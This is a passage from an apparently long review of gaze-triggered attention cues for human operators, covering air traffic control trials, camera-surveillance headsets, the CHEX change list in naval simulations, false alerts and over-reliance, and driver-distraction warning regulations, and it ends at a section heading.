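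Even after the controller looks at an event, the software keeps checking whether they have resolved it, usually by entering an instruction for the aircraft or coordinating with a colleague. If the event is still open after a set time and the controller has not looked back for a while, the cues start again. A rule like this would have given the nine pilots in the 747 study a second chance.

### Five controllers in Budapest

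In January 2019, five Hungarian controllers tested the aid in a simulation of flight-centric control, a newer method in which each controller looks after certain aircraft wherever they fly, instead of all the aircraft in one block of airspace. Each controller worked for an hour with the aid and an hour without it. Two of them used the aid in the first hour and the other three in the second.

The software logged 114 events that triggered a cue, or one every 2.2 minutes for each controller. Of these, 95 were handovers, 15 were medium-term conflicts and four were short-term conflicts. After a cue appeared, controllers took an average of 8.3 seconds to look. The average was 3.1 seconds for conflicts, which implies about 9.3 seconds for handovers.

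These times can't show that the cues helped, because the software logged them only when the aid was on. Controllers might have looked at the same aircraft just as soon without it. Ohneiser and colleagues also don't report how many events controllers looked at before a cue was due, so we don't know how many unnecessary cues the eye tracker prevented.

Controllers looked at 75 of the aircraft or conflicts while only the frame was showing, 30 after the spotlight appeared and nine after the coloured rim appeared. Ohneiser and colleagues take this decline as support for the design, but the numbers would fall even if the stronger cues worked no better than the frame, because events already found don't reach the next stage. Controllers found 66% of the events at the first stage. If they had also found 66% of the remaining events at the second, and the stages lasted equally long, the split would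 have been about 75, 26 and 13. The actual split is only slightly better, and all nine responses at the rim stage came from two people.

The controllers also rated both versions of the workstation:

| Rating | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, single rating (1–10) | 8.25 | 9.0 |
| Situation awareness, five questions (1–7) | 5.84 | 5.72 |
| Peak workload (1–10) | 5.4 | 4.8 |
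| Average workload (1–10) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Workload, nine questions (1–10) | 5.16 | 3.96 |
| Acceptance (1–10) | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| Confidence (1–10) | 4.5 | 5.95 |

Ohneiser and colleagues had only five participants and did not test any of these differences for significance. They call peak workload "much lower" with the aid, but the drop of 0.6 is less than half the standard deviation of the ratings. The two measures of situation awareness moved in opposite directions. The workload ratings do suggest that the cues added little to the controllers' workload, even though the system produced one every couple of minutes.

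Acceptance rose most, but it started very low. The controllers disliked the flight-centric workstation, which they thought filtered information badly and gave them a poor picture of the traffic. When events are hard to find on a display, people may welcome almost any highlighting, including a frame that appears for every event regardless of where they are looking. The trial did not test a frame like that. Most controllers said they would also like the aid on their normal workstations, but they had not tried it there.

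The controllers' complaints were mild and mostly about cues they did not need. Cues for medium-term conflicts came too early, and controllers asked for them no more than eight minutes ahead, to avoid false alerts. Some wanted handover cues only when an aircraft had already crossed the boundary without a handover. One said the aid sometimes pulled his attention from a problem he needed to concentrate on, and thought it might suit trainees better. In response, Ohneiser and colleagues suggest that the software hold back further cues for a "working time" after a controller notices an important event.

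### Three ways to miss a warning

Controllers can miss even a flashing warning. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) reports that they missed a blinking signal before the runway collision at Haneda Airport in Japan in January 2024. That paper and *Vigilant Air Traffic Control* (Li and Li, 2024) describe the same experiment, which tested whether software can use eye movements to work out how somebody missed a warning.

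Twenty-six postgraduate students watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic and counted aircraft as they entered, took off and landed. Meanwhile, 189 warnings appeared in a separate part of the screen for ten seconds each, and the students had to record the type of each one. Li and colleagues sorted the failures by what the students looked at and what they recorded:

| Failure | How the researchers defined it | Number |
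|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No fixation on the warning | 328 |
| Looking without seeing | A fixation, but no record | 109 |
| Misunderstanding | A fixation and the wrong record | 95 |

Most failures were therefore the kind a basic gaze-triggered cue is designed to catch. But in 204 of the 532 (38%), the student had looked at the warning, so a system that treats looking as proof of awareness would not have given a cue.

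#### How well the software recognised each failure

Li and colleagues trained several machine-learning models on measures such as the number and length of fixations on the warning, the time before the first fixation, the size of eye movements, blinking and pupil size. The best models identified the right category (one of the three failures or correct detection) in 74% of cases, compared with about 25% for guessing. The best accuracy rose to 79% when the models also had information on whether a warning had directly followed another.

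This success is partly due to how the categories are defined. A student who did not look at the warning has no fixations on it, and the number of fixations is one of the model's inputs. The best models recognised this category almost perfectly, and a one-line rule could do the same. If the models got all of these cases right, their accuracy on the other three categories was about 65% from gaze alone and 72% with the added information, compared with about a third for guessing.

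The models had another advantage that a live system would lack. The eye data stopped when a student recorded a warning but ran for the full ten seconds if the student recorded nothing. The length of the eye data affects how many fixations and blinks it contains, so the models could partly detect whether the student had responded. A live system would have to wait ten seconds for the same information, and by then the warning would have gone.

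Mistakes would also be far more common in real use, because the researchers gave the models roughly equal numbers of each category. In the experiment, students correctly recorded about 89% of the 4,914 warnings, assuming no data were lost. One of the better models found 82% of the cases of looking without seeing, and was right 82% of the time when it chose that category. This implies that it wrongly chose that category for about 10% of the warnings students had seen and recorded. At the same rates, it would make about 430 wrong identifications and 89 right ones across all the warnings in the experiment.

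A simpler method would work whenever operators have to respond to a warning, even if only to acknowledge it. Software can then use the response and the fixation record to sort the failures, as the researchers did when they labelled them. A model is useful mainly where the right response may be to do nothing, which is common in air traffic control. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of conflict alerts and 61% of low-altitude warnings near airports needed no action from the controller.

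#### Why the same cue won't fix all three

Li and Li trace each failure to a different stage of situation awareness and propose a remedy for each. People who don't look need a better warning display. People who look without seeing are overloaded and need less to do. People who misunderstand need training. Only the warning display is a cue in the usual sense, and Li and Li have not tested any of the remedies.

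Suppose a warning appears because an aircraft has to climb. If the controller has not looked at it, a brighter frame or a spoken alert can draw their eyes to it, and the software can stop the cue once they look. If they looked at it while thinking about another aircraft, drawing their eyes back may not make them take it in. The software could instead ask for an acknowledgement or postpone less urgent messages. If the controller has mistaken the warning for a landing problem and acted on that, a flashing frame does not show them the mistake. The cue has to state what is wrong, for example that the aircraft is still too low.

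The type of failure also depended on how closely the warnings followed one another. When one warning directly followed another, students more often looked without seeing. They misunderstood fewer of these warnings, perhaps partly because there were only 68 of them, compared with 121 that came after a gap. Making a warning more conspicuous would probably do little for someone still dealing with the previous one.

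Ohneiser and colleagues instead argue that the reason for a failure hardly matters for safety, because their cues return if the event remains unresolved. This is more robust than trying to infer the reason from eye movements, because it works whether the controller never looked, looked without seeing, or gave an instruction that did not solve the problem. However, the returning cue is the same frame and spotlight, so a controller whose instruction failed can tell that something is still wrong but not what. It may be safest to use the state of the traffic to decide whether to give a cue, and the gaze record to choose which kind.

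### A headset for people who watch security cameras

Security camera software usually has no such record of what is happening. Since the 2010s, researchers at Université Laval and the electronics company Thales have been developing Scantracker, an aid that works without one. The prototype that Tremblay, Lafond and colleagues describe in *Gaze-aware cognitive assistant for multiscreen surveillance* uses an eye tracker to calculate how long ago the operator last scanned each camera feed.

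*Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) summarises the tests of the early versions of Scantracker. In the first test, people watched a simulated city through eight cameras, with up to six on the monitors at a time, and looked for incidents such as fires and fights. Those who had Scantracker spent less time on visual search than a group without it, but they detected no more incidents. Later versions with a mobile eye tracker and a headset also improved measures of scanning.

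For the headset version, Williot, Lafond and colleagues moved the notifications into the wearer's view of the room (*Adaptation of a Gaze-Aware Security Surveillance Support Tool for Augmented Reality*, 2021), and Lafond, Williot and colleagues revised the notifications' design (*Improving Usability of a Gaze-Based Surveillance Support Tool Through User-Centered Design*, 2021). The mixed-reality headset, Microsoft's HoloLens 2, can draw a mark that appears to sit on a real screen, so Scantracker needs only a model of where each picture is on the wall. It can therefore work in almost any control room without a connection to the cameras.

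It gives three kinds of notification:

| Problem | What triggers it | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | No inspection of a camera for 10 minutes | Four flashing yellow chevrons around the picture |
| Tunnelling | At least 80% of recorded gaze on one camera for 2 minutes | An orange bar that runs around the picture for 3 seconds |
| Low vigilance | Fixations or eye movements well below the operator's own baseline | A small clipboard and coffee cup, suggesting a 10-second rest with eyes closed |

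If a neglected camera is outside the operator's view, the chevrons appear at the top right with the camera's name. They vanish when the operator looks at the camera, or after 40 seconds. Only a steady gaze of about a second counts as an inspection.

#### At Quebec City Airport

Marois and colleagues tested the headset in the airport's operations centre, where staff watch 60 camera pictures on a video wall. They also answer calls, write reports and coordinate with guards, mostly using four monitors on their desks. Ten operators took part during their normal shifts, which determined whether they used Scantracker. Four used it for a total of 13 sessions, and six worked as usual for a total of 12. Each session lasted about an hour.

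Security rules prevented the researchers from interfering with the work, and the researchers report no results for scanning or detection. Detection would have been almost impossible to measure anyway. Marois and colleagues cite an estimate that a camera operator in a local police station encounters one critical incident every four days. At that rate, assuming eight-hour shifts, the 13 sessions with the headset would contain an average of 0.4 incidents.

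Operators in both groups rated their workload as low, and the ratings were about the same. Mental demand, for example, averaged 2.8 out of 10 with Scantracker and 2.6 without it. Marois and colleagues conclude that the tool did not substantially affect workload, but four people are too few to establish that. Their analysis is consistent with a difference of up to 1.3 points in either direction on mental demand, and the evidence for no difference was weak on every measure.

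The groups differed most in how well operators thought they had performed, at 9.4 out of 10 without the headset and 6.2 with it. Marois and colleagues suggest that the notifications made people more aware of the cameras they were neglecting. That is possible, and the lower ratings might even be healthy if the operators without the headset were overconfident. But the difference is uncertain once the analysis allows for the two groups being different people. The headset may also have got in the way.

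Operators rated the neglect notifications 4.0 out of 10 for usefulness, the vigilance ones 3.6 and the tunnelling ones 2.3. In the 2021 usability study, the averages were 7.0, 5.0 and 5.5. The researchers think that experienced staff need the tool less in routine work and that it may be more useful to trainees or in busy periods. Notifications may also seem more useful in a simulation, where incidents are frequent, than in an airport where nothing happens for days.

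The operators' comments were more favourable than their ratings. One, who had a lot of computer work, said the notifications were a helpful reminder to go back to the cameras. Another could not concentrate on office tasks because they were always waiting for the next notification. A third complained of being told to look at some cameras while trying to watch others. Marois and colleagues therefore suggest showing neglect notifications only when the operator is busy with something else.

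The headset's tinted visor made it hard to read a dim telephone display, and one operator found the headset rather heavy. Its menu opened whenever it detected the wearer's hands, so one person accidentally switched off the neglect notifications while typing. But the headset caused no nausea and few headaches, and its eye tracker delivered usable data 96% of the time.

### What an operator can conclude from a cue

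A frame around an aircraft in the controllers' system means that a specific task is waiting. The prediction behind a conflict alert may be wrong, but the controller can check it against the aircraft's height and course, and the software can check afterwards whether the problem is gone. Yellow chevrons around a camera mean only that the operator has not inspected it for ten minutes. They vanish once the operator looks, and the software cannot detect whether the operator missed a theft.

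A neglected camera is very unlikely to show anything important. If one critical incident occurs every four eight-hour shifts, and all 60 cameras are equally likely to show it, the chance that it started on a given camera in the past ten minutes is about 1 in 11,500. Scantracker leaves at least two minutes between neglect notifications, so an operator would get at most 30 an hour. Even at that rate, they would follow the chevrons for 48 shifts on average before finding an incident. Each notification would be accurate, since the operator had neglected the camera, but most operators would soon stop expecting to find anything.

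The two-minute gap also means that Scantracker cannot ensure that operators see every camera every ten minutes. If they looked only where the chevrons pointed, they would take two hours to see all 60 cameras. Many incidents are also much shorter than ten minutes. An operator who inspects a camera once in that period has about a 5% chance of looking during a 30-second event.

Neglect can also be deliberate. An operator may ignore an empty corridor for an hour because the trouble is at the check-in desks. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) note in *Attune*, a study of people supervising robots, that eye tracking alone cannot show why someone's gaze moved. Marois and colleagues propose giving some cameras priority. The team behind the red frames planned to do the same with panels.

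Neglect cues are still useful in both jobs. Most of the Hungarian controllers wanted a cue on any aircraft they had not looked at for a long time, as in MINIMA, in addition to the cues for conflicts and handovers. Camera operators may benefit from dividing their attention equally between cameras. Marois and colleagues cite research in which people who did so were more likely to detect incidents.

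Camera systems could also move closer to air traffic control by using software that recognises events in the pictures. AttentionAR, which Pei and colleagues presented in 2025, uses this approach outside the control room. Zhou and colleagues describe it as an augmented-reality interface that monitors the user's attention and places hazard alerts in their headset. Unlike chevrons, a cue from such a system can show what the danger is, but only if the software recognises the hazard correctly and quickly enough to leave time to react. If the software misses a hazard, the lack of an alert could mislead the operator more than having no alert system at all.

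## When added cues overload the operator

Software can detect every change correctly and still leave its operator worse off. The best-studied example is CHEX (Change History EXplicit), a list that records changes on a tactical display. CHEX helped people a great deal when they only had to report changes. When they also had to identify threats and defend a ship, they missed about as many changes with the list as without it. With the list, they also found the work more mentally demanding, and hostile aircraft hit the ship more often.

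CHEX does not use the operator's gaze, but any added signal can have the same drawbacks, and a gaze trigger reduces only some of them.

### A list that remembers changes

Harvey Smallman designed CHEX for naval crews who watch aircraft on a map. When an aircraft changes, for example by turning toward the ship, the software adds a row to a table beside the map. The row gives the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. Clicking a row circles the aircraft on the map, and clicking an aircraft highlights its rows. The rows stay in the table, so someone who has been away can read what happened instead of comparing the map with their memory of it.

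*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes) tested five displays on 35 people, each of whom used only one. Each 15-minute scenario had about 50 aircraft on the map at a time, some 36 significant changes, and five interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes. People with CHEX missed no changes and reported them 57% faster than people with a plain map. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John) reports that people with the plain map caught only 60% of the changes.

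On another display, a small red triangle marked each aircraft that had changed. People with the triangles also missed few changes but made more errors than any other group. A triangle showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so people often had to guess. Halos and blinking boxes have the same limitation.

The test suited CHEX very well. The participants' only job was to report significant changes. The table listed only significant changes and the software made no mistakes, so participants could do most of the job by working down the table.

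### The same list in a busier task

*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016) tested CHEX in a simulation where detecting changes was only part of the job. Fifty-one students defended a ship, 25 with CHEX and 26 without it. They had to classify each aircraft on the radar by counting how many of five properties were threatening, judge how soon the hostile ones would arrive, and fire missiles at them. During the task, some aircraft that had been harmless or uncertain turned hostile. Each student faced 128 of these critical changes in 64 minutes. A change counted as missed if the student took no action on the aircraft within 15 seconds.

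Students missed 14.9% of the critical changes with the CHEX list and 13.2% without it, or about 19 and 17 of the 128. The difference was not significant (p = .30), and the published statistics are consistent with anything from 1.6 percentage points fewer misses with CHEX to 5.1 more, which rules out a large benefit. But hostile aircraft hit the ship significantly more often with CHEX (p = .008). The effect was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the average student with CHEX did worse than roughly 78% of those without it.

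In a second experiment, 39 other students used the same simulation but only had to report critical changes. This time the list helped. Students with it missed far fewer changes (p < .001) and reported them faster. The table compares the two experiments, with ratings from 1 to 10:

| Measure | Full task, without / with CHEX | Change detection only, without / with CHEX |
|---|---|---|
| Mental load | 6.29 / 7.17 | 7.21 / 6.02 |
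| Time pressure | 6.43 / 6.83 | 6.20 / 5.07 |
| Share of time looking at the list | – / 2.4% | – / 11.5% |
| Share of aircraft selected through the list | – / 12.5% | – / 45.5% |

All the differences in ratings were significant except the one for time pressure in the full task.

Vallières and colleagues conclude that the full task left too little attention for the list. That is plausible, but the mental load ratings fit it poorly. Without CHEX, students who only had to detect changes rated their load almost a point higher than students who had four tasks. People probably judge effort against what they expect of their own task, so ratings from different groups are hard to compare.

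The list may have helped more in the second experiment partly because each row took less work to check. The software in that experiment worked out each aircraft's threat level, so a student could select an aircraft from the list and see at once whether the change mattered. In the first experiment, the student had to count the threatening properties again.

#### What the eye tracker showed

An eye tracker recorded whether students looked at each aircraft in the 15 seconds after it turned hostile. They looked at about 89% of the critical changes without CHEX and 88% with it, but with CHEX they failed to act on a larger share of the changes they had looked at (p = .003). The researchers attribute this to overloaded attention, which left students unable to take in what they saw.

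The average looking times, in seconds, show where the extra attention went:

| Change | Aircraft, without CHEX | Aircraft, with CHEX | Row in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Detected | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.35 |

When students with CHEX missed a change, they spent slightly less time looking at the aircraft and another half second looking at the list. Reading the row in the list evidently did not make up for taking in too little from the radar.

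This evidence is weaker than it appears, because a look at a change's row in the table also counted as a look at the change. Any fixation within 50 pixels was enough, so one glance at the table could count as a look at several changes listed close together. The table also made the radar smaller and brought the aircraft closer together, so looks were a little more likely to be counted by accident there too. Some students may also have noticed a change but been too busy to act on it within 15 seconds.

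If the researchers are right, a gaze trigger could not have prevented the extra failures. Without CHEX, students missed about 17 changes and failed to look at about 14, so they missed at least three that they had looked at. With CHEX, that number was at least four. The basic trigger treats all of these changes as seen.

### Two tools that slowed recovery

In *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment*, Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues (2015) used the same simulation to test whether such tools help people resume work after an interruption. Of 62 students, 20 had a change table based on CHEX, 21 had a timeline showing when each aircraft would reach the ship, and 21 had neither. In half of the scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while the students answered questions about the mission.

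Students without a tool took 2.1 seconds to make their first click after the interruption, compared with 2.6 seconds with the table and 3.0 with the timeline. Both delays were statistically significant. They also destroyed hostile aircraft sooner than students with the timeline (p < .02), and perhaps sooner than those with the table (p < .10). The table raised ratings of mental load and time pressure, but the timeline did not raise either significantly.

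This seems to contradict Sasangohar's convoy experiment, in which a timeline cut recovery from 28 seconds to about 10. But the convoy commanders had to find out about important events they had missed. In the experiment by Hodgetts and colleagues, no aircraft turned hostile during an interruption or in the 20 seconds on either side of it. That made the timing comparison cleaner, but it also meant the change table had no critical events to show. The recovery times therefore include the delay the tools add but almost none of the time they might save.

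Hodgetts and colleagues suggest that the tools narrowed students' attention. In the first three seconds after an interruption, students without a tool moved their eyes between areas of the screen 2.7 times, compared with 2.0 times for those with the timeline and 1.9 for those with the table. Students without a tool also looked mostly at the outer part of the radar, while the others looked mostly at its centre. However, this difference in where they looked was already there just before the interruptions, and it may come from the layout, since a tool on the right of the screen moves the centre of the radar toward the middle.

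### A cue takes time to read

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give a simple formula for how long it takes to find a target among similar objects:

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time needed to inspect each one, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. Without a cue, people find the target after checking half of the objects on average. A perfect cue cuts the time to a + T because they inspect only one object, but reading and following the cue also takes time. The cue saves time only if that extra time is less than (n/2 − 1)T.

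In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, T, the time needed to check one aircraft, was about 0.33 seconds. At that speed, a cue saves time if the operator can read and follow it in less than 7.9 seconds with 50 aircraft on the screen, or 1.3 seconds with ten. The original CHEX test had about 50 aircraft and the ship-defence simulation had no more than ten, so there was less searching for the list to replace in the simulation. This can't be the whole explanation, because CHEX still helped with ten aircraft when students had no other task. Checking an aircraft in that test also took a click, which makes T longer and raises the time limit for a useful cue.

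The form of the cue affects how much time it saves. In that earlier experiment, a headset arrow pointing at the target saved five seconds, a small map saved four and a picture of the target saved one. With the map, people had to relate an overhead view to the room in front of them, and with the picture, they still had to search for a match.

A cue that people find quickly does not necessarily speed up their work. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Drone Delivery Interaction Interfaces*, compared two kinds of pop-up for delivery drone operators, one that appeared when triggered and one that stayed on display. They kept data from 32 students, half with each kind. Students with the triggered pop-ups looked at key information sooner, but the researchers report that the difference was not significant. Task times and workload ratings did not differ significantly either.

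The study is weak evidence that the two kinds of pop-up are equivalent. On the third task, which took about 190 seconds, the average times differed by only two seconds, but the data are consistent with either kind being nearly half a minute faster. The study also had no group without pop-ups, so it can't show whether either kind was worth the interruption.

Operators spend no time reading the cues that a gaze trigger withholds. They also avoid the effort of deciding whether to consult a permanent list, an effort that Vallières and colleagues suspect was part of the problem with CHEX. But a sentence about a lost drone takes just as long to read when gaze triggers it.

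### Clutter hides other things

Anything added to a display competes with what is already there. In *On the Go with AR* (Kim, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), people wearing a headset walked through an indoor space and searched for real and virtual gems. Denser virtual decoration, covering about two-thirds of the walls, made them turn their heads more and made them less likely to be aware of a conspicuous model of Godzilla that was not part of the search. The experiment shows the effects of a busy view rather than of cues in particular, because the decoration was not meant to guide anyone.

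Cues can crowd a map without helping. In an earlier CHEX experiment that Smallman and St. John describe, people with a plain map identified 34% of critical changes. Adding a simple table improved on that, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not help further. People with the full CHEX table, which had no circles but let them jump from a row to the aircraft, were 40% faster than people with the circles on a crowded map. Smallman and St. John had predicted that the circles would distract people, but the ability to jump to the aircraft could explain the difference just as well.

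#### Choosing what to mark

The more direct remedy for clutter is to mark fewer things. In *Evaluation of Simulated Recognition Aids for Human Sensemaking in Applied Surveillance Scenarios*, Frame, Maresca and colleagues (2024) showed novices and intelligence analysts overhead videos of simulated compounds. Small globes marked either all the people and vehicles or only the signs relevant to working out what was happening. Marking only the relevant signs helped people identify them, but marking all the people and vehicles did not. Neither kind of mark helped people make sense of the scene, which the researchers tested partly by asking them to predict events. Even well-chosen marks may therefore improve only the first level of situation awareness.

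Marking everything can work in simpler tasks. *Errors in visual search* uses eye tracking to study how cues around every possible location reduce errors when people look for a T among Ls. In that task, the danger is skipping an item, and people can easily identify each item once they look at it properly. A supervisor who sees 20 marked vehicles still has to work out which one matters.

The CHEX table in the ship-defence simulation logged every change in the same way, whether or not it was critical. Each four-minute scenario contained eight critical changes and 25 non-critical ones, so only 24% of the logged changes were critical. Vallières and colleagues suggest putting the most important changes at the top, though software that ranks changes will sometimes rank them wrongly.

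A gaze trigger would shorten the list, but it could make the remaining entries less relevant. Suppose operators look at 89% of the critical changes, as the students did, and at half of the others. The trigger would then produce about one critical cue and 12 or 13 unimportant ones per scenario, so only 7% of the cues would be critical. The better operators are at picking out what matters, the larger the share of cues for things they were right to ignore. A gaze trigger therefore needs a good rule for which events should trigger a cue.

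*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) proposes deciding separately whether to show each highlight. Its software predicts where a person monitoring drones will look next and how a highlight would change that. It then uses reinforcement learning, a method that improves choices by trial and error, to decide when highlighting is worthwhile. This could prevent badly timed highlights, but it would still depend on correctly judging which information the person needs.

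### False alerts teach people to ignore cues

People who get many false alerts often stop responding to the real ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) review several examples in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. In a simulated drone task by Dixon and Wickens, people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system with a high false-alarm rate. In work by Madhavan and colleagues, an aid missed 20% of targets and gave false alarms 40% of the time. People trusted it less when it made mistakes on targets they found easy, even if it was perfect on the hard ones.

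That second finding is bad news for gaze-triggered cues, because a cue about something the operator has just seen is a very obvious mistake.

Such mistakes can account for a large share of the cues even if the tracker is usually right. In the ship-defence experiment, students without CHEX looked at about 114 critical changes and did not look at the other 14. If a tracker failed to register 5% of the looks, a gaze trigger would give about six needless cues along with the 14 useful ones. At 10%, it would give about 11 needless cues, or 45% of the total. The share rises as operators become more attentive, because they make more looks that the tracker can miss and leave fewer changes unseen.

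An event-triggered system would have produced 114 cues about changes that the students looked at anyway, so the gaze trigger produces far fewer needless cues. But an operator may judge the two systems differently, because an alarm that sounds for every change is at least predictable. Gaze-triggered cues are supposed to appear only when the operator has missed something, so an operator who gets one by mistake is wrongly told that they missed something.

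People do not always learn to ignore unreliable cues, though. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested this on 163 people, most of them online. Participants searched for a T among Ls on a noisy background that imitated breast tissue in a mammogram. A third of the images contained a T. One group got no cues. In the other two, a red circle sometimes marked one letter. When there was a T, the circle marked it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other.

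| | No circles | Circle on 75% of Ts | Circle on 25% of Ts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T when the circle marked it | – | 89% | 84% |
| Found the T when the circle marked another letter | – | 42% | 62% |
| Found the T overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |

Circles also appeared on half of the images without a T. Including these, only 37.5% of the circles contained a T in the group with more accurate circles, and only 12.5% in the group with less accurate ones. Yet when the circle was right, even the group with less accurate circles found the T much more often than people without circles did. That group evidently kept checking the circles, at least over the 300 images of the main test. Checking a circle took only a moment in this test, and operators who have to stop other work to check an alert may give up sooner.

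### Events without a cue

The same experiment shows that relying on cues can do harm. People with the more accurate circles found 15 percentage points more of the Ts overall, but when a circle marked the wrong letter, they did 21 points worse than people with no circles. The less accurate circles did not cause this drop. Moher and colleagues call the effect early quitting, because people tend to stop searching too soon after checking the marked item.

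The result applies most directly to cues that point to the wrong place, since every unmarked T came with a circle somewhere else. The design also encouraged reliance on the circles, because in the two groups that had them, an image with no circle never contained a T. Still, it is common in supervision for a cue to point to one event while another goes unmarked. For example, a drone may go down without any alert while a cue draws the commander to a late strike.

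People can rely most on the cues that work best. Warden and colleagues had 56 people search a room with 48 objects, and for one group the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. The arrow and the small map helped more than the picture, but people also followed the most effective cue more blindly when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues cite earlier military experiments in which headset cues made people less likely to detect high-priority threats that had no cue. Any system that detects only some kinds of event carries this risk, because operators may search less for the others.

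Withholding cues about things the operator has already seen does not prevent over-reliance on cues and may make it worse. An operator who learns that the software points out whatever they skip has a reason to skip more, and some of the pilots and students in the cockpit studies described doing something similar. A missing cue also becomes ambiguous, because it can mean either that the software has detected no event, as in an event-triggered system, or that it has wrongly registered the operator as having seen one.

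Researchers could test whether cues make people more likely to miss uncued events by including some events that never produce a cue and comparing how often people miss them with and without the system. If people miss more of them with the system, its benefit for cued events has to be large enough to compensate.

### Annoyance, workload and performance

A cue can affect an operator's annoyance, workload or performance without affecting the other two. Annoyance is how people feel about the cues. Researchers usually measure workload with ratings, often from NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure and similar burdens. Performance is how well people do the job, including the parts the cues were not meant to help with.

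A designer who checks only workload ratings can miss the harm an added cue does to performance. In the first CHEX comparison, people rated the red triangles as low in workload but made the most errors with them, presumably because guessing what had changed was easier than finding out. In the study by Hodgetts and colleagues, interruptions made students slower to destroy hostile aircraft but did not significantly change their ratings of mental load. The timeline also made their defence worse without significantly raising either rating.

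Smith and colleagues tested 36 naval personnel who searched sonar images of the sea floor during more than 24 hours without sleep. Software marked possible threats in three of the four sessions. Detection accuracy stayed stable across those three sessions, but participants trusted the software less and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The only session without the marks took place while participants were still alert, so the experiment can't show how far their accuracy would have dropped without the software.

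Frequent use of an aid is not a reliable sign that it helps. In the first CHEX comparison, some people could replay the period they had missed at 20 times normal speed. Replay made them slower to report changes than people with a plain map, yet they used it 31, 34 and 31 times in the first, second and third scenarios. A lack of complaints can also mislead, as in the interviews by Jei and colleagues.

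Evaluations of attention cues have to measure performance on the operator's whole job. If Vallières and colleagues had counted only missed changes in the busier task, they would have found that CHEX did not help, but not that it did harm. They found the harm because they also counted hits on the ship, which the list was not designed to reduce.

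## Warnings that bring drivers' eyes back to the road

The driver of a partly automated car supervises software that steers, maintains speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has to watch the road and step in when the software can't handle a situation. Many of these cars have a camera aimed at the driver's face and give a warning when the driver looks away for too long. These warnings are probably the most widely used gaze-triggered cues.

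The warnings get drivers to look back at the road, but looking does not always prevent a collision. In test-track experiments, 21 of 76 drivers who had such warnings still ran into an obstacle, and most of those 21 were looking ahead for the last five seconds before they hit it.

### From a look away to a stopped car

Software can warn a driver to look at the road without knowing what is happening there, whereas a cue about a lost drone requires software that can detect the loss. The driver warning depends only on whether the driver's gaze is on the road, so tracker error is also less of a problem. An error of 1 or 2 degrees can make the software confuse two neighbouring drones on a map, but it rarely makes it confuse the windscreen with a phone in the driver's lap.

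UN Regulation No. 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Its original version, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, counts drivers as visually disengaged when their eyes or head point away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer defines those areas but can't include the dashboard or instrument panel. Above 10 km/h, the regulation sets these deadlines for a driver who keeps looking away:

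| Stage | Latest time | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road, with a visual signal and usually a sound or vibration | 5 seconds | 139 m |
| Stronger request, always with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 222 m |
| Alert telling the driver to take control at once | 13 seconds | 361 m |
| Car begins bringing itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 500 m |

A manufacturer can warn sooner, skip stages or give several warnings together. The first request needs no sound or vibration if the system can establish that the driver has seen the visual signal. If the car starts a safe stop more than once in a drive, the system must stay unavailable until the driver restarts the car.

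The regulation also requires the car to show a hands-on request after 5 seconds without hands on the wheel, but the car can wait up to 5 seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. Later versions of the rules let gaze substitute for hands on the wheel to a greater extent.

### The rules in late 2026

UNECE, the UN body that hosts negotiations on vehicle rules, summarises the first set of changes in *UN R171* (2024). These changes let cars start manoeuvres themselves and let some systems stop asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. A second set goes further by letting cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel elsewhere, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that countries adopted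 the second set in June 2026. Amendments of this kind normally take effect at least six months after the vote, which would mean early 2027.

The original version may also change. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026) lists proposed amendments to how a system judges visual disengagement and when it locks a driver out. It lists no changes to the paragraphs that set the deadlines in the table. Negotiators sent these amendments forward for a vote in November 2026.

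UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) summarises a January meeting at which China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the group drafting the changes didn't answer the question, replying that each new version adds uses rather than correcting safety problems in the last one. Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and car-initiated manoeuvres bring these systems too close to full automation.

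A separate EU rule requires distraction warnings whether or not the car has any automation. According to *Understanding Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, a guide by the driver-monitoring supplier Seeing Machines, the warning must start within 6 seconds at speeds from 20 km/h, and within 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h, when a driver looks continuously into a defined zone away from the road. It must combine a visual signal with sound, vibration or both. The start dates are 7 July 2024 for newly approved models and 7 July 2026 for all new vehicles in the categories covered, according to the Norwegian legal site Europalov. Countries adopted UN Regulation No. 183, which is based on the EU rule, in March 2026, according to UNECE's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

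#### Looks that stay under the limit

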